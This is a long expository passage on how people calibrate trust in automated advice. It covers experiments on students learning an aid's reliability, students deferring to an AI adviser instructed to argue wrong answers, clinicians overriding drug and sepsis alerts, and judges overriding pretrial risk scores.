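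Practice improves people's estimates of an automated aid's reliability, but people rarely update those estimates in a Bayesian way. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed experiments in which 240 students classified ships with an automated aid. Each student made 120 or 160 decisions and got feedback after every one. Their estimates of the aid's reliability moved towards the truth but lagged behind it, never fully caught up and depended heavily on the latest result. The researchers fitted eight models of learning to each student. Among students whom one model clearly fitted best, that model was the Bayesian one for 0% to 9%, depending on the version of the experiment, and one with no learning for 7% to 47%.

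The model that did best overall keeps two running averages, one slow and one fast, and switches to the fast one when they differ widely. In one version of the experiment, the slow average gave each new result a weight of about 3% and the fast one about 35%. Bayes' rule in the earlier example gives a new result a weight of 4.3% after 20 answers and 0.5% after 200. Someone using the slow average therefore reacts too little to new results for about the first thirty answers and too much after that, so her estimate never settles.

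Whether giving recent results more weight is a fault depends on whether the system stays the same. In seven of the eight versions, the aid's reliability changed without warning, and a person who gave every old result full weight would have been slow to notice. If a vendor may replace the model at any time, it makes sense to pay extra attention to recent results.

### The same adviser with and without answers

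All these participants got some kind of feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) withheld it from some participants. Students first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of them with the language model GPT-4.5 and answered again. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for, right or wrong. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student, and the researchers counted how many students switched to its answer.

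In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. In the second, 128 students did not. The final question was one the students felt unsure about. Because the two experiments took place at different times, the researchers ran a third with 420 students and decided at random who would see the answers. This time the final question was one the student had answered correctly, with about 95% confidence on average, so anyone who gave in ended up wrong. The figures below for this experiment cover the 203 students who had conversations, since the rest saw only a one-line hint.

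| Final question | Correct answers shown? | Adviser right four times | Right twice | Wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure | Yes | 95% gave in | 80% | 61% |
| Student unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Student sure and correct | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Student sure and correct | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

The adviser's record made a large difference when the answers were shown, but the researchers detected no difference when they weren't. The ten-point gap in the last row could easily be chance.

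Even with feedback, 61% of unsure students followed an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row, compared with about 40% expected from random switching. On a two-choice question, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because students can pick the other answer, but most didn't do this.

The good record also misled students. Two thirds of those who had seen the adviser get four out of four right then let it persuade them to abandon a correct answer they had been nearly certain of. They had inferred too much from the record. Four successes are very little evidence, compatible with an error rate as high as 53% by the 95% standard used for the rule of three.

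Why did the others learn nothing? Without the correct answers, a user can still notice how often the AI agrees with her. If she is right with probability a and the AI is right with probability s, independently, they agree on a two-choice question with probability

a·s + (1 − a)(1 − s)

A user who is right 90% of the time can learn a lot about an AI's accuracy from how often it agrees with her, because agreement falls from 90% with a perfect AI to 10% with one that is always wrong. If she is right only half the time, agreement is 50% however accurate the AI is. Jones and colleagues chose the four early questions so that each student had been wrong on two of them and the adviser agreed with the student on two. This meant students couldn't use agreement to judge the adviser, as people can in some real settings. But people often ask an AI about things they don't know, and agreement is a weak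 clue in those cases anyway.

Students did notice some bad arguments. In the third experiment's early conversations without feedback, the adviser won 81% of disagreements when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. But students were no less willing to believe the adviser after rejecting a false claim. They seem to have needed someone to confirm that it had been wrong. Even confirmation didn't always change what they did, an example of the gap between trust and reliance that Lee and See described. The unsure students who had watched the adviser fail four times rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, yet most still followed it.

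A fourth experiment, with 386 adults who were always shown the answers, compared GPT-5 with human advisers. In the final round, the AI persuaded 90% of people if it had been right four times and 55% if it had been right twice. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. This fits the earlier finding that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person, although these human advisers were strangers with no special knowledge and often explained even correct answers badly.

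The AI also began with a large advantage, winning 83% of disagreements in the first round, compared with 50% for humans. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems starts high and is lost more than gained. This may be slightly overstated, because the AI was usually arguing for the truth in that first round. In a fairer comparison, a good record raised its success rate from 74% to 90%. Still, people deferred heavily to an AI with no record, at the stage when checking matters most. A hospital that lets each doctor decide how closely to check a new system will probably get too little checking at the start.

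These experiments may exaggerate how easily people give in. Participants earned nothing for correct answers, the conversations in the first experiment lasted just over a minute on average, and the adviser tried to mislead people about half the time. A doctor responsible for a patient has more reason to look things up, though she may not have time.

### Late, partial and missing feedback

Jones and colleagues argue that prompt and unambiguous feedback may be the exception in real life. It takes months to find out whether financial or dietary advice was right, a job application can fail for reasons unrelated to the advice behind it, and some historical and political questions never get a settled answer. Feedback is easier to get in some other kinds of work. Biswas and colleagues point out that a programmer can run a piece of code and see whether it works.

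Repeat prescriptions are closer to the difficult end. Suppose a clinic renews a hundred prescriptions a day, and the wrong dose of a blood-pressure drug takes ninety working days to cause visible harm. By the time anyone discovers the first bad renewal, the system has handled another 9,000, and until then its record appears free of errors. Even when a patient gets worse, the drug may not be the reason.

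Partial feedback can also make a system seem more reliable than it is. If a doctor notices only 60% of errors, a system that is right 90% of the time will seem to her to be right 94% of the time. More experience makes her more confident in that estimate without correcting it.

The clinic therefore has to produce the missing answers itself, for instance by having a second doctor check a random sample blind. It may not need to report back on every case, since a single summary screen changed people's reliance in the speed-dating experiments. But those participants saw the summary within the same session, and a monthly report might have less effect. Biswas and colleagues suggest showing users a running count of verified answers, such as eight out of ten, which would also remind a doctor how short the record is.

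Some doctors will probably not change their minds even then, since many participants didn't change theirs when they had the correct answer in front of them. This is another reason to set in advance the error rate that would justify less checking, instead of letting each doctor decide based on their confidence.

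## Doctors overriding medication and sepsis alerts

Hospitals have decades of data on how professionals respond to automated advice, because prescribing software logs each warning and what the doctor did next. Doctors override most of these warnings, going ahead with the order unchanged. They may be tired or careless, or the warnings may be bad, and the override rate alone can't show which.

### What happens when an alert appears

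When a doctor orders a drug, such as a painkiller for a patient who already takes a blood thinner, the software compares it with the patient's other drugs and recorded allergies and, in some hospitals, with laboratory results. If the order matches a rule in the drug database, an alert appears. The doctor can cancel the order, change it, or override the alert. Some systems let her override it with one click, while others require a password or a reason.

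*Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, 2009) breaks down how a doctor responds to an alert. The doctor has to read the alert, understand it, weigh the drug's risk against its benefit and select the option she intended. The log records an override if she skips the text, misreads it or clicks the wrong button, but also if she reads the alert carefully and rightly decides that the patient needs the drug. Accepting an alert can also be a mistake if a false warning leads her to cancel a useful treatment.

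When Van der Sijs was in charge of the prescribing system at the Erasmus University Medical Center in the Netherlands, doctors complained about useless alerts and admitted they often overrode them without reading them. Doctors can also have good reasons to override an alert. The patient may have tolerated the same combination before, or the doctor may plan to monitor its effects. The medication list may also be out of date, so the alert concerns a drug the patient no longer takes.

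### How often doctors override

One chapter of the thesis is a review that van der Sijs and colleagues first published in 2006. It covers 17 papers and puts override rates at 49% to 96%, except for serious overdose alerts, of which doctors overrode about a quarter. These are some of the results:

| Setting | Drug orders | Alerts per 100 orders | Alerts overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching hospital, Amsterdam | 150,358 | 36 | 90% |
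| Teaching hospital, Birmingham | 87,789 | 20 | 90% |
| Teaching hospital, Seattle | 42,641 | 11 | 78% |
| Primary care, Boston | 24,034 | 14 | 94% |
| Primary care, Montreal | 6,260 | 30 | 55% |

Override rates have stayed high since. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, pooled studies of drug interaction warnings and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of the warnings, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* (2026) reports a 98% override rate for 850,672 medication alerts from 2023.

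How often doctors override alerts also depends on how easily the software lets them continue. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a specialist hospital with three levels of alert. The system stopped the prescription after 97% of 3,427 mandatory alerts, 54% of 68,341 warnings and 1% of 52,146 reminders. The pooled rate is 33%, which isn't close to the rate for any single level. The 97% doesn't show that doctors agreed with the mandatory alerts, because the hospital made those the hardest to ignore.

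### An accurate test with mostly false alarms

Even a fairly accurate system can produce mostly false alerts if the condition it looks for is rare. Suppose software screens 1,000 patients for a condition that 2% of them have. It flags 80% of the patients who have the condition (its sensitivity) and does not flag 90% of those who don't (its specificity).

Twenty patients have the condition, and the software flags 16 of them and misses four. Of the 980 who don't have it, the software wrongly flags 10%, or 98. That makes 114 alerts, of which 16 are true. The share of alerts that are true is called the positive predictive value, and in general it is

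(prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

Here the share of alerts that are correct is 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.098), or 14%, so a doctor who investigates every alert and makes no mistakes will dismiss 86% of them.

Dismissing alerts without investigating can even make sense. The earlier inequality for when review is worthwhile also applies to alerts, with the positive predictive value replacing the error rate. Suppose, as before, that investigating costs $5, wrong reactions cost $1 and the doctor catches 60% of the real problems she looks for. If one alert in seven is true, investigating is worthwhile only when a missed problem costs more than about $71. Many drug alerts concern minor interactions that would cost less than that if missed, but missing a life-threatening infection would cost far more.

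Both kinds of alert appear on the same screen to the same person. Melissa Baysari, a researcher at the University of Sydney, suggests in Australian Pharmacist's *Are pop-ups doing more harm than good?* that overriding becomes a habit that helps clinicians get through their work quickly. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) likewise describes false alerts making overriding automatic, so that clinicians overlook the true ones.

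Two doctors who each get the 114 alerts above could both have an override rate of 86% even if only one of them reads the alerts. The first doctor investigates them all, dismisses the 98 false ones and treats the 16 patients who need it. The second dismisses 98 at random without reading them. On average, only about two of the 16 patients she treats have the condition, and she dismisses about 14 true alerts.

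### Telling bad alerts from tired doctors

Reviewers have to read the patients' charts to tell the two doctors apart. They sample overrides and judge, against written criteria, whether each was appropriate given what the doctor could have known. The results differ greatly between types of alert.

Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, studied alerts about drugs that are risky for people with poor kidney function. Doctors overrode 3,221 of 4,120, and reviewers judged only 29.4% of a sample of 289 overrides appropriate. Allergy alerts had almost the same override rate, but reviewers judged over 96% of those overrides appropriate, according to AHRQ PSNet (2019), a US government site on patient safety. Multiplying the override rate by the share of inappropriate overrides gives the number of alerts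 that doctors wrongly dismissed:

| Alerts | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Wrongly dismissed per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy, outpatients | 77% | over 96% | about 3 or fewer |
| Kidney function, outpatients | 78% | 29% | about 55 |
| All types, outpatients | 53% | about 53% | about 25 |
| Allergy, interaction and duplicate drugs, inpatients | 73% | about 60% | about 29 |

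The third row comes from an outpatient system in which 157,483 alerts appeared on about two million orders, and the fourth comes from three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. A hospital that looked only at override rates would treat allergy and kidney alerts as the same problem. Hospitals should probably show fewer allergy alerts and find out why doctors ignore the kidney ones.

Reviewers' criteria also affect how many overrides are judged appropriate. In the outpatient system in the third row, reviewers judged only 12% of kidney overrides appropriate, compared with 29% in the work by Cho and colleagues. O'Sullivan and colleagues found studies in which 3.2% of overrides were inappropriate and others in which more than 90% were. Differences between alerts and hospitals must explain some of that range, but differences in how strict reviewers were probably explain some of it too.

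A high share of appropriate overrides doesn't prove that doctors are reading the alerts, either. The second doctor in the example dismissed 98 alerts unread, and 84 of those were false. Reviewers would judge 86% of her overrides appropriate, because 86% of the alerts were false. To test whether she is paying attention, they also need to review the alerts she accepted. If true alerts are no more common among the alerts she accepted than among those she overrode, reading them isn't helping her tell true alerts from false ones.

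An alert can be factually correct and still be unhelpful. In one paper that van der Sijs reviews, experts agreed with 95.6% of doctors' decisions to override valid alerts. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, reviewed the charts for 382 alert cases in an emergency department and found that only 7.3% were clinically relevant.

Too many poor alerts wear down doctors' attention. Researchers call this alert fatigue, but they rarely measure it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews. Only one defined a measure of fatigue, which was the number of alerts, and only three reported whether overrides were appropriate.

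Ray and colleagues point out that a tired doctor who dismisses everything should override all types of alert at similar rates, whether or not they are useful. The matching rates for allergy and kidney alerts fit that pattern, but the overall outpatient rate was only 53%, so doctors must have dismissed some other types much less often. Doctors may not know how dangerous certain drugs are for weak kidneys, in which case fewer alerts won't help but a clearer explanation might.

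### Whether the alerts help patients

If most alerts are useless, ignoring them should do little harm, and research on drug-interaction warnings roughly supports this. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies with 43,413 patients. The alerts changed prescribing modestly but didn't significantly reduce harmful interactions. The odds ratio was 0.86, where 1 means no effect, and the 95% interval of 0.56 to 1.34 includes both a useful benefit and some harm.

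For *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*, Baysari's team compared five Australian hospitals before and after they introduced electronic records. Two hospitals turned on interaction alerts and three didn't. Baysari told Australian Pharmacist that the alerts didn't reduce clinically relevant interactions or harm to patients. She also had trouble finding hospitals willing to leave the alerts off, because everyone assumed they worked.

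These results could reflect bad alerts or tired doctors, because even a correct alert can't help if nobody reads it. A randomised trial in nine intensive care units tested software that showed alerts only for high-risk drug combinations. Patients received 12% fewer of those combinations, according to AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*. This suggests that doctors can still respond to warnings when there are fewer false ones. However, the fall in risky prescriptions doesn't show that injuries also fell.

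In intensive care, reviewers judged about four in five overrides appropriate, but the inappropriate ones were six times as likely as the appropriate ones to be associated with actual or potential harm from a drug.

### A sepsis model that followed the doctors

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so many American hospitals use software to look for sepsis. The best-known is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health-records company Epic. It calculates a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes.

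*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), by Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan, tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays. The model's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't, was 0.63. Random guessing would achieve 0.5, and Epic had reported a much higher figure. At the alert threshold, the model's sensitivity was 33% and its specificity 83%, and 12% of its alerts were true, according to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026). Staff who dismissed an alert were usually right, but the larger problem was that the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases.

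Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that a higher threshold would reduce false positives for attending physicians and nurses. That is true, but raising the same model's threshold can't catch more cases and will usually miss more. Epic and the researchers also disagreed about what counts as sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

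*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) describes a later, more damaging finding. The model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases when researchers used data from the whole hospital stay, but in only 63% when they used data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and in 53% when they used data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model's first version used antibiotic orders as an input, so it was partly detecting the doctors' own suspicion. A doctor who has already started treatment has good reason to dismiss a sepsis alert, but the alert still counts as a success in the model's record.

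Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. It beat the first version at every site. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers set each threshold so that the model caught 60% of cases:

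| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold score | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The model ranked patients best at MetroHealth, but a larger share of its flags were false there than in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common. MetroHealth could learn little from a good record in Oregon about how many false alarms to expect. Michigan could not copy Emory's threshold of 37 either, because it needed a threshold of 14 to catch the same share of cases.

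The last column also makes the alerts look better than they would to a nurse, because it counts each patient once. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes and can flag the same patient repeatedly. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeats for eight hours, but Wong and colleagues found that most of the remaining alerts were false.

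Such figures are also an imperfect track record because an alert can help create the evidence that it was right. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to do both. Sepsis rates didn't change noticeably when the new version arrived, so a large effect of this kind is unlikely.

The improvement hasn't reached every hospital. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first.

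### Fast responses and fewer deaths

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) has a much better reputation. Researchers at Johns Hopkins developed it with nurses and intensive care doctors. At one community hospital, TREWS replaced a pop-up based on fixed rules, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*.

In 2022, Roy Adams and colleagues reported on a sepsis alert system that monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. They focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before anyone gave them antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower (a relative reduction of 18.7%), after adjustment for how ill the patients were.

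Fast responses to TREWS may not be what saved those lives, because nobody assigned patients to fast or slow responses at random. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* gives the obvious alternative explanation, that some alerts went unanswered because the care team was small or overwhelmed. Those patients might have done worse with or without an alert.

A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 1,000 patients with sepsis are on quiet wards, where 10% die, and another 1,000 are on overstretched wards, where 20% die. Staff confirm 80% of alerts promptly on the quiet wards and 40% on the overstretched ones, and prompt confirmation has no effect on survival. The prompt group then has 160 deaths among 1,200 patients (13.3%) and the slow group has 140 among 800 (17.5%), a gap of 4.2 percentage points caused entirely by the difference between wards.

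Adams told Freethink that a broad team had tried to control for as many factors as possible. That would remove much of the distortion if their data captured how stretched each clinical team was, but some may remain. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* overstates the result by calling it a trial that showed reduced mortality. Every patient studied also had a TREWS alert, so the comparison can't show how many would have died without the system. Randomly choosing which wards get the alerts first would be a better test.

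The TREWS researchers were right to examine what happened after the alert. The figures for Epic's second version measure how well it predicts sepsis, and Wong and colleagues say they didn't measure its effect on deaths. A hospital deciding how much to rely on either system needs evidence both of how well it predicts sepsis and of what happens after its alerts.

### Following wrong advice

Doctors can also override too little. Automation bias means following a system's wrong output because the system produced it, as in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues described earlier. Radiologists with moderate experience did almost as badly as beginners. They rated 24.8% of mammograms correctly when the supposed AI suggestion was wrong, down from 81.3% when it was right. In the inequality for review, the share of errors they caught is therefore about a quarter, although they could have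 assessed most of those images correctly on their own.

The contrast with drug alerts probably partly reflects what the doctors had seen before. The radiologists' first ten suggestions were all correct, whereas a doctor who gets 114 alerts, of which 16 are true, learns within days that most are false. Timing may also matter, because a drug alert warns against a decision the doctor has already made, while the radiologists saw a suggestion before making theirs.

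The override rate alone doesn't show whether a system's advice is good, because doctors may accept or override it without checking. One way to test whether they are checking is to mix in a few cases with known answers, including some where the system is deliberately wrong, and count how many of those errors they catch. The test has to use simulated or old cases, so that a missed error can't affect a patient.

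### Doctors who lose practice

Regular use of a system may also make doctors worse at working without it, a concern that pilots share. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps during colonoscopy. They looked only at procedures done without the AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) before the AI was introduced and 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards.

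The drop is about a fifth, and it appeared within three months. Its 95% interval is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. But the patients before and after were different people, and the researchers couldn't hold everything else constant. The centres also did far more colonoscopies in the second period (1,382, including those with AI), so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. The result is a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that AI use caused the decline.

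If the decline is real, it distorts the comparison used to decide how much authority a system deserves. An AI that would find adenomas in 25% of patients when working alone would look worse than the doctors before they started using AI, but better than the same doctors three months later, even though the AI had not improved. This is another reason to measure the doctors before the system arrives and keep that figure as the standard. The hospital should also keep measuring how they perform without the system, because they are the fallback if it has to be switched off.

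### Using overrides as evidence

Override logs are still worth keeping because they take little effort to keep, cover every alert, and show reviewers where doctors and software disagree. A sudden rise in overrides for one drug or ward may be the first sign that an update has broken a rule. But the logs also need checking. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data* checked 65 overridden alerts by hand and found that only 88% matched, because some alerts were missing from the charts.

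The reasons that doctors enter are less useful. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the most common ones, such as "Will monitor", give little indication of whether fatigue played a part. A hospital could instead check whether the monitoring took place. For a drug that can disturb the heart's rhythm, for example, it could count how many patients had an electrocardiogram after the override.

Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a lasting fall in the share of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes. Nobody has validated this measure yet, but it is much better than tracking the override rate. At one hospital in van der Sijs's review, overrides of allergy alerts rose from about half to about three quarters over five years. Doctors may have been becoming fatigued or the alerts may have been getting worse, and the hospital could have found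 out which by reviewing charts from the first and fifth years.

Analyzing overrides can't reveal which patients the software missed, because doctors can only override alerts that appear. In the worked example, the software missed four people among the 886 it didn't flag. Reviewers would have to check 467 of those 886 charts, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the four. Missed cases take a lot of work to find, but they are the errors that matter most if doctors start to treat the absence of an alert as reassurance.

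Overrides also disappear as a system gains authority. When a renewal system acts without a clinician, nobody can reject its decision beforehand, so the hospital loses this evidence just as it starts to depend on the system more. The hospital would have to judge the system by blind checks and patients' later health instead.

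## Judges overriding pretrial risk scores

Judges' overrides of risk scores are harder to assess than doctors' overrides of alerts. Reviewers can usually find out what happened to a doctor's patient, but when a judge detains someone before trial, no one can learn how that person would have behaved if released.

### From a score to a decision

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant can stay free until trial. The judge can release the person on a promise to return, add conditions such as regular check-ins, demand money bail or order detention. The main risks of release are that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again, both of which researchers call pretrial misconduct.

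A pretrial risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to commit misconduct if released. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of jurisdictions use. The PSA uses the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. Each jurisdiction applies its own formula to turn these results into a recommendation, so two counties can give the same person identical scores but different recommendations.

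The judge doesn't have to follow the recommendation. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city that has its own scoring system. Judges there get a report with the scores, the recommendation and some facts the algorithm ignores, such as whether the defendant is homeless. They generally decide from this report before the hearing, which takes place by video and usually lasts less than five minutes.

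### Outcomes that nobody sees

*The Selective Labels Problem* gave a name to the gap in the courts' evidence. Labels are the recorded outcomes, and they are selective because the judge's own decision determines which of them exist. Suppose a judge and an algorithm each consider the same 1,000 defendants, and each would release 800:

| Who would release them | Defendants | Committed misconduct |
|---|---|---|
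| Both | 700 | 90 |
| Only the judge | 100 | 30 |
| Only the algorithm | 100 | unknown |
| Neither | 100 | unknown |

The judge's decisions took effect, so the misconduct rate among the people she released is known to be 15% (120 of 800). The algorithm's rate depends on how many of 100 jailed people would have committed misconduct if released, which the table doesn't show. If 20 would have, the algorithm's rate is 13.75%, lower than the judge's, but if 40 would have, it is 16.25%, which is higher.

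We can't assume that the 100 detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same scores. The judge may have detained them because of something the score leaves out, such as a threat to a witness, in which case they were more dangerous than their scores suggest. The judge's record is also incomplete, because it shows every mistaken release but no mistaken detentions. A judge who detains someone against a recommendation to release them will therefore never be proved wrong.

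### Learning from lenient judges

Courts often assign cases to whichever judge is on shift, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) used this to compare an algorithm's decisions with those of judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants and a strict one releases 800 of a similar 1,000. The algorithm then picks the 100 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900 to detain. The judge actually released the remaining 800, so their outcomes are known, and researchers can compare their misconduct rate with that of the strict judge's 800.

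Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges made large mistakes. Mullainathan, one of the researchers, later said in summary that judges release many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones. A key problem seemed to be that judges treated noise as useful information.

This comparison still can't cover people whom even the lenient judge detained. Angelova and colleagues estimate their outcomes by extending a line. Imagine that, among defendants with low scores, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 12% of those released, and judges who release 90% see it in 13%. If the trend continues, a judge who released everyone with low scores would see 14%. That is an estimate for the whole group, including those who were in fact detained. The researchers repeated this for a range of score cutoffs, which gave them the algorithm's misconduct rate at each possible release rate. They then calculated,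 for each judge,

difference = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

Holding the release rate fixed matters because a judge may override the algorithm just to release more people. The difference is zero if she ranks defendants by risk as the algorithm does, however often she overrides it, and positive if her overrides pick the wrong people.

### The overrides of 62 judges

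Angelova and colleagues analyzed 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. The algorithm recommended detention in about 16% of cases, and judges released the defendant in 54% of those. Judges also overrode 12% of the recommendations to release. Overall, they overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases.

At the judges' existing release rates, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than it would have been under the algorithm. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better; 69% did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. Angelova and colleagues later published the paper in the *Review of Economic Studies* with the same headline figures.

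The 90% estimate is more robust than the result about random choice. Its standard error is 6 points, so the true share is probably at least 78%. The estimate barely changed when the researchers counted only missed court dates, counted only new arrests, or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. It was still at least 87% when they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and made the assumption most favorable to the judges about everyone else. From ordinary court records alone, without the random assignment of cases, the share could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

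The standard error on the 69% is 14 percentage points, so the true share could be as low as 42%. The 69% also depends on an estimate that misconduct would have been 14.7% if everyone had been released, compared with 15.9% among the defendants judges did release. Since judges released 83% of defendants, this implies that the people they detained would have had a misconduct rate of about 9%, which is surprisingly lower than the rate among those they released. That may be true, but an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% would change the 9% by about six points.

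### What the better judges did differently

The successful judges didn't override the scores less often than the others, so, as with doctors' alerts, the override rate was no guide to whether the overrides were good. The two groups didn't differ clearly in experience, gender, race or political affiliation, although former police officers were less likely to be among the successful judges. Both groups also used the information in the score in much the same way.

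Better and weaker judges seem to differ in how they used facts the algorithm didn't have. Weaker judges were harsher on people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although these facts predicted little. They were more lenient than the better judges when a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to the community, which did predict misconduct. They also relied more on money bail, while the better judges more often required supervision or treatment for drugs and alcohol. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to demographic facts such as race, though the sample is small.

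Weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated news. After a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly moved. Across all the judges, misconduct didn't noticeably fall after such cases, so the extra detentions seem to have achieved little. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found a similar effect for elections in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*. Just before the vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, again with little change in misconduct.

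Letting only the good judges override would be difficult, because the estimates for most individual judges are too imprecise to tell who is good. Skill does persist: a judge's results in the first half of her cases correlated at 0.64 with those in the second half, after allowing for noise. But a judge's track record, like a machine's, can be too short to show that skill reliably, and the average judge had about 610 cases and, at an override rate of 18%, only about 110 overrides.

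### Trials that hide the score at random

These findings compare judges with an algorithm that never decided a case alone. A randomised trial can directly test whether showing judges a score improves their decisions.

Randomly choosing the cases in which judges see the score also gets around part of the missing data. Suppose judges see the score in 1,000 randomly chosen cases and don't see it in another 1,000. Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released. If 600 such people go free in the first group and 580 in the second, then showing the score spared about 20 people an unnecessary restriction, even though nobody knows how many people in either group were restricted unnecessarily.

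In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) applied this reasoning to interim data from Dane County, Wisconsin, where the PSA recommended either cash bail or release without payment. Seeing the recommendation raised judges' agreement with it from 70% to about 75%, but their decisions were no more accurate. Following the PSA every time would have been worse than letting judges decide without it, because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it. They also found that Llama 3, an older language model, was too harsh when given the same facts.

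*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. Among defendants with a new-crime score of 5, 45% were released without payment when the court saw the assessment, compared with 58% when it didn't. Overall, 28% of defendants were arrested for a new crime in cases with the assessment and 27% in cases without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities didn't change either.

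Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons. The score separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly in Dane County, and bail itself seemed to deter hardly anyone. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would commit misconduct if released without payment but not if given bail. Because bail would make no difference for the other 95%, even a perfect score could do little good.

In the newest trial, from four counties in Utah, Imai and colleagues analysed 9,855 first arrests and found that judges were harsher than the PSA. In 52.7% of all cases decided without the score, judges set cash bail when the PSA would have recommended release. With the score, they overrode a release recommendation this way in 46.1% of all cases. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad one thinks unnecessary bail is compared with a new crime, and the decisions made with the score generally look better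 the more weight unnecessary bail gets.

The Wisconsin result doesn't necessarily contradict the one from the mid-Atlantic city, where the algorithm outperformed nine judges in ten, because the two studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm to each judge's release rate, which tests only how well it ranks people. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendation as given, including a cutoff stricter than the judges'. The scoring systems also differed, and Wisconsin's apparently ranked people badly. An algorithm can therefore rank defendants better than judges do and still make worse decisions if someone sets the cutoff in the wrong place.

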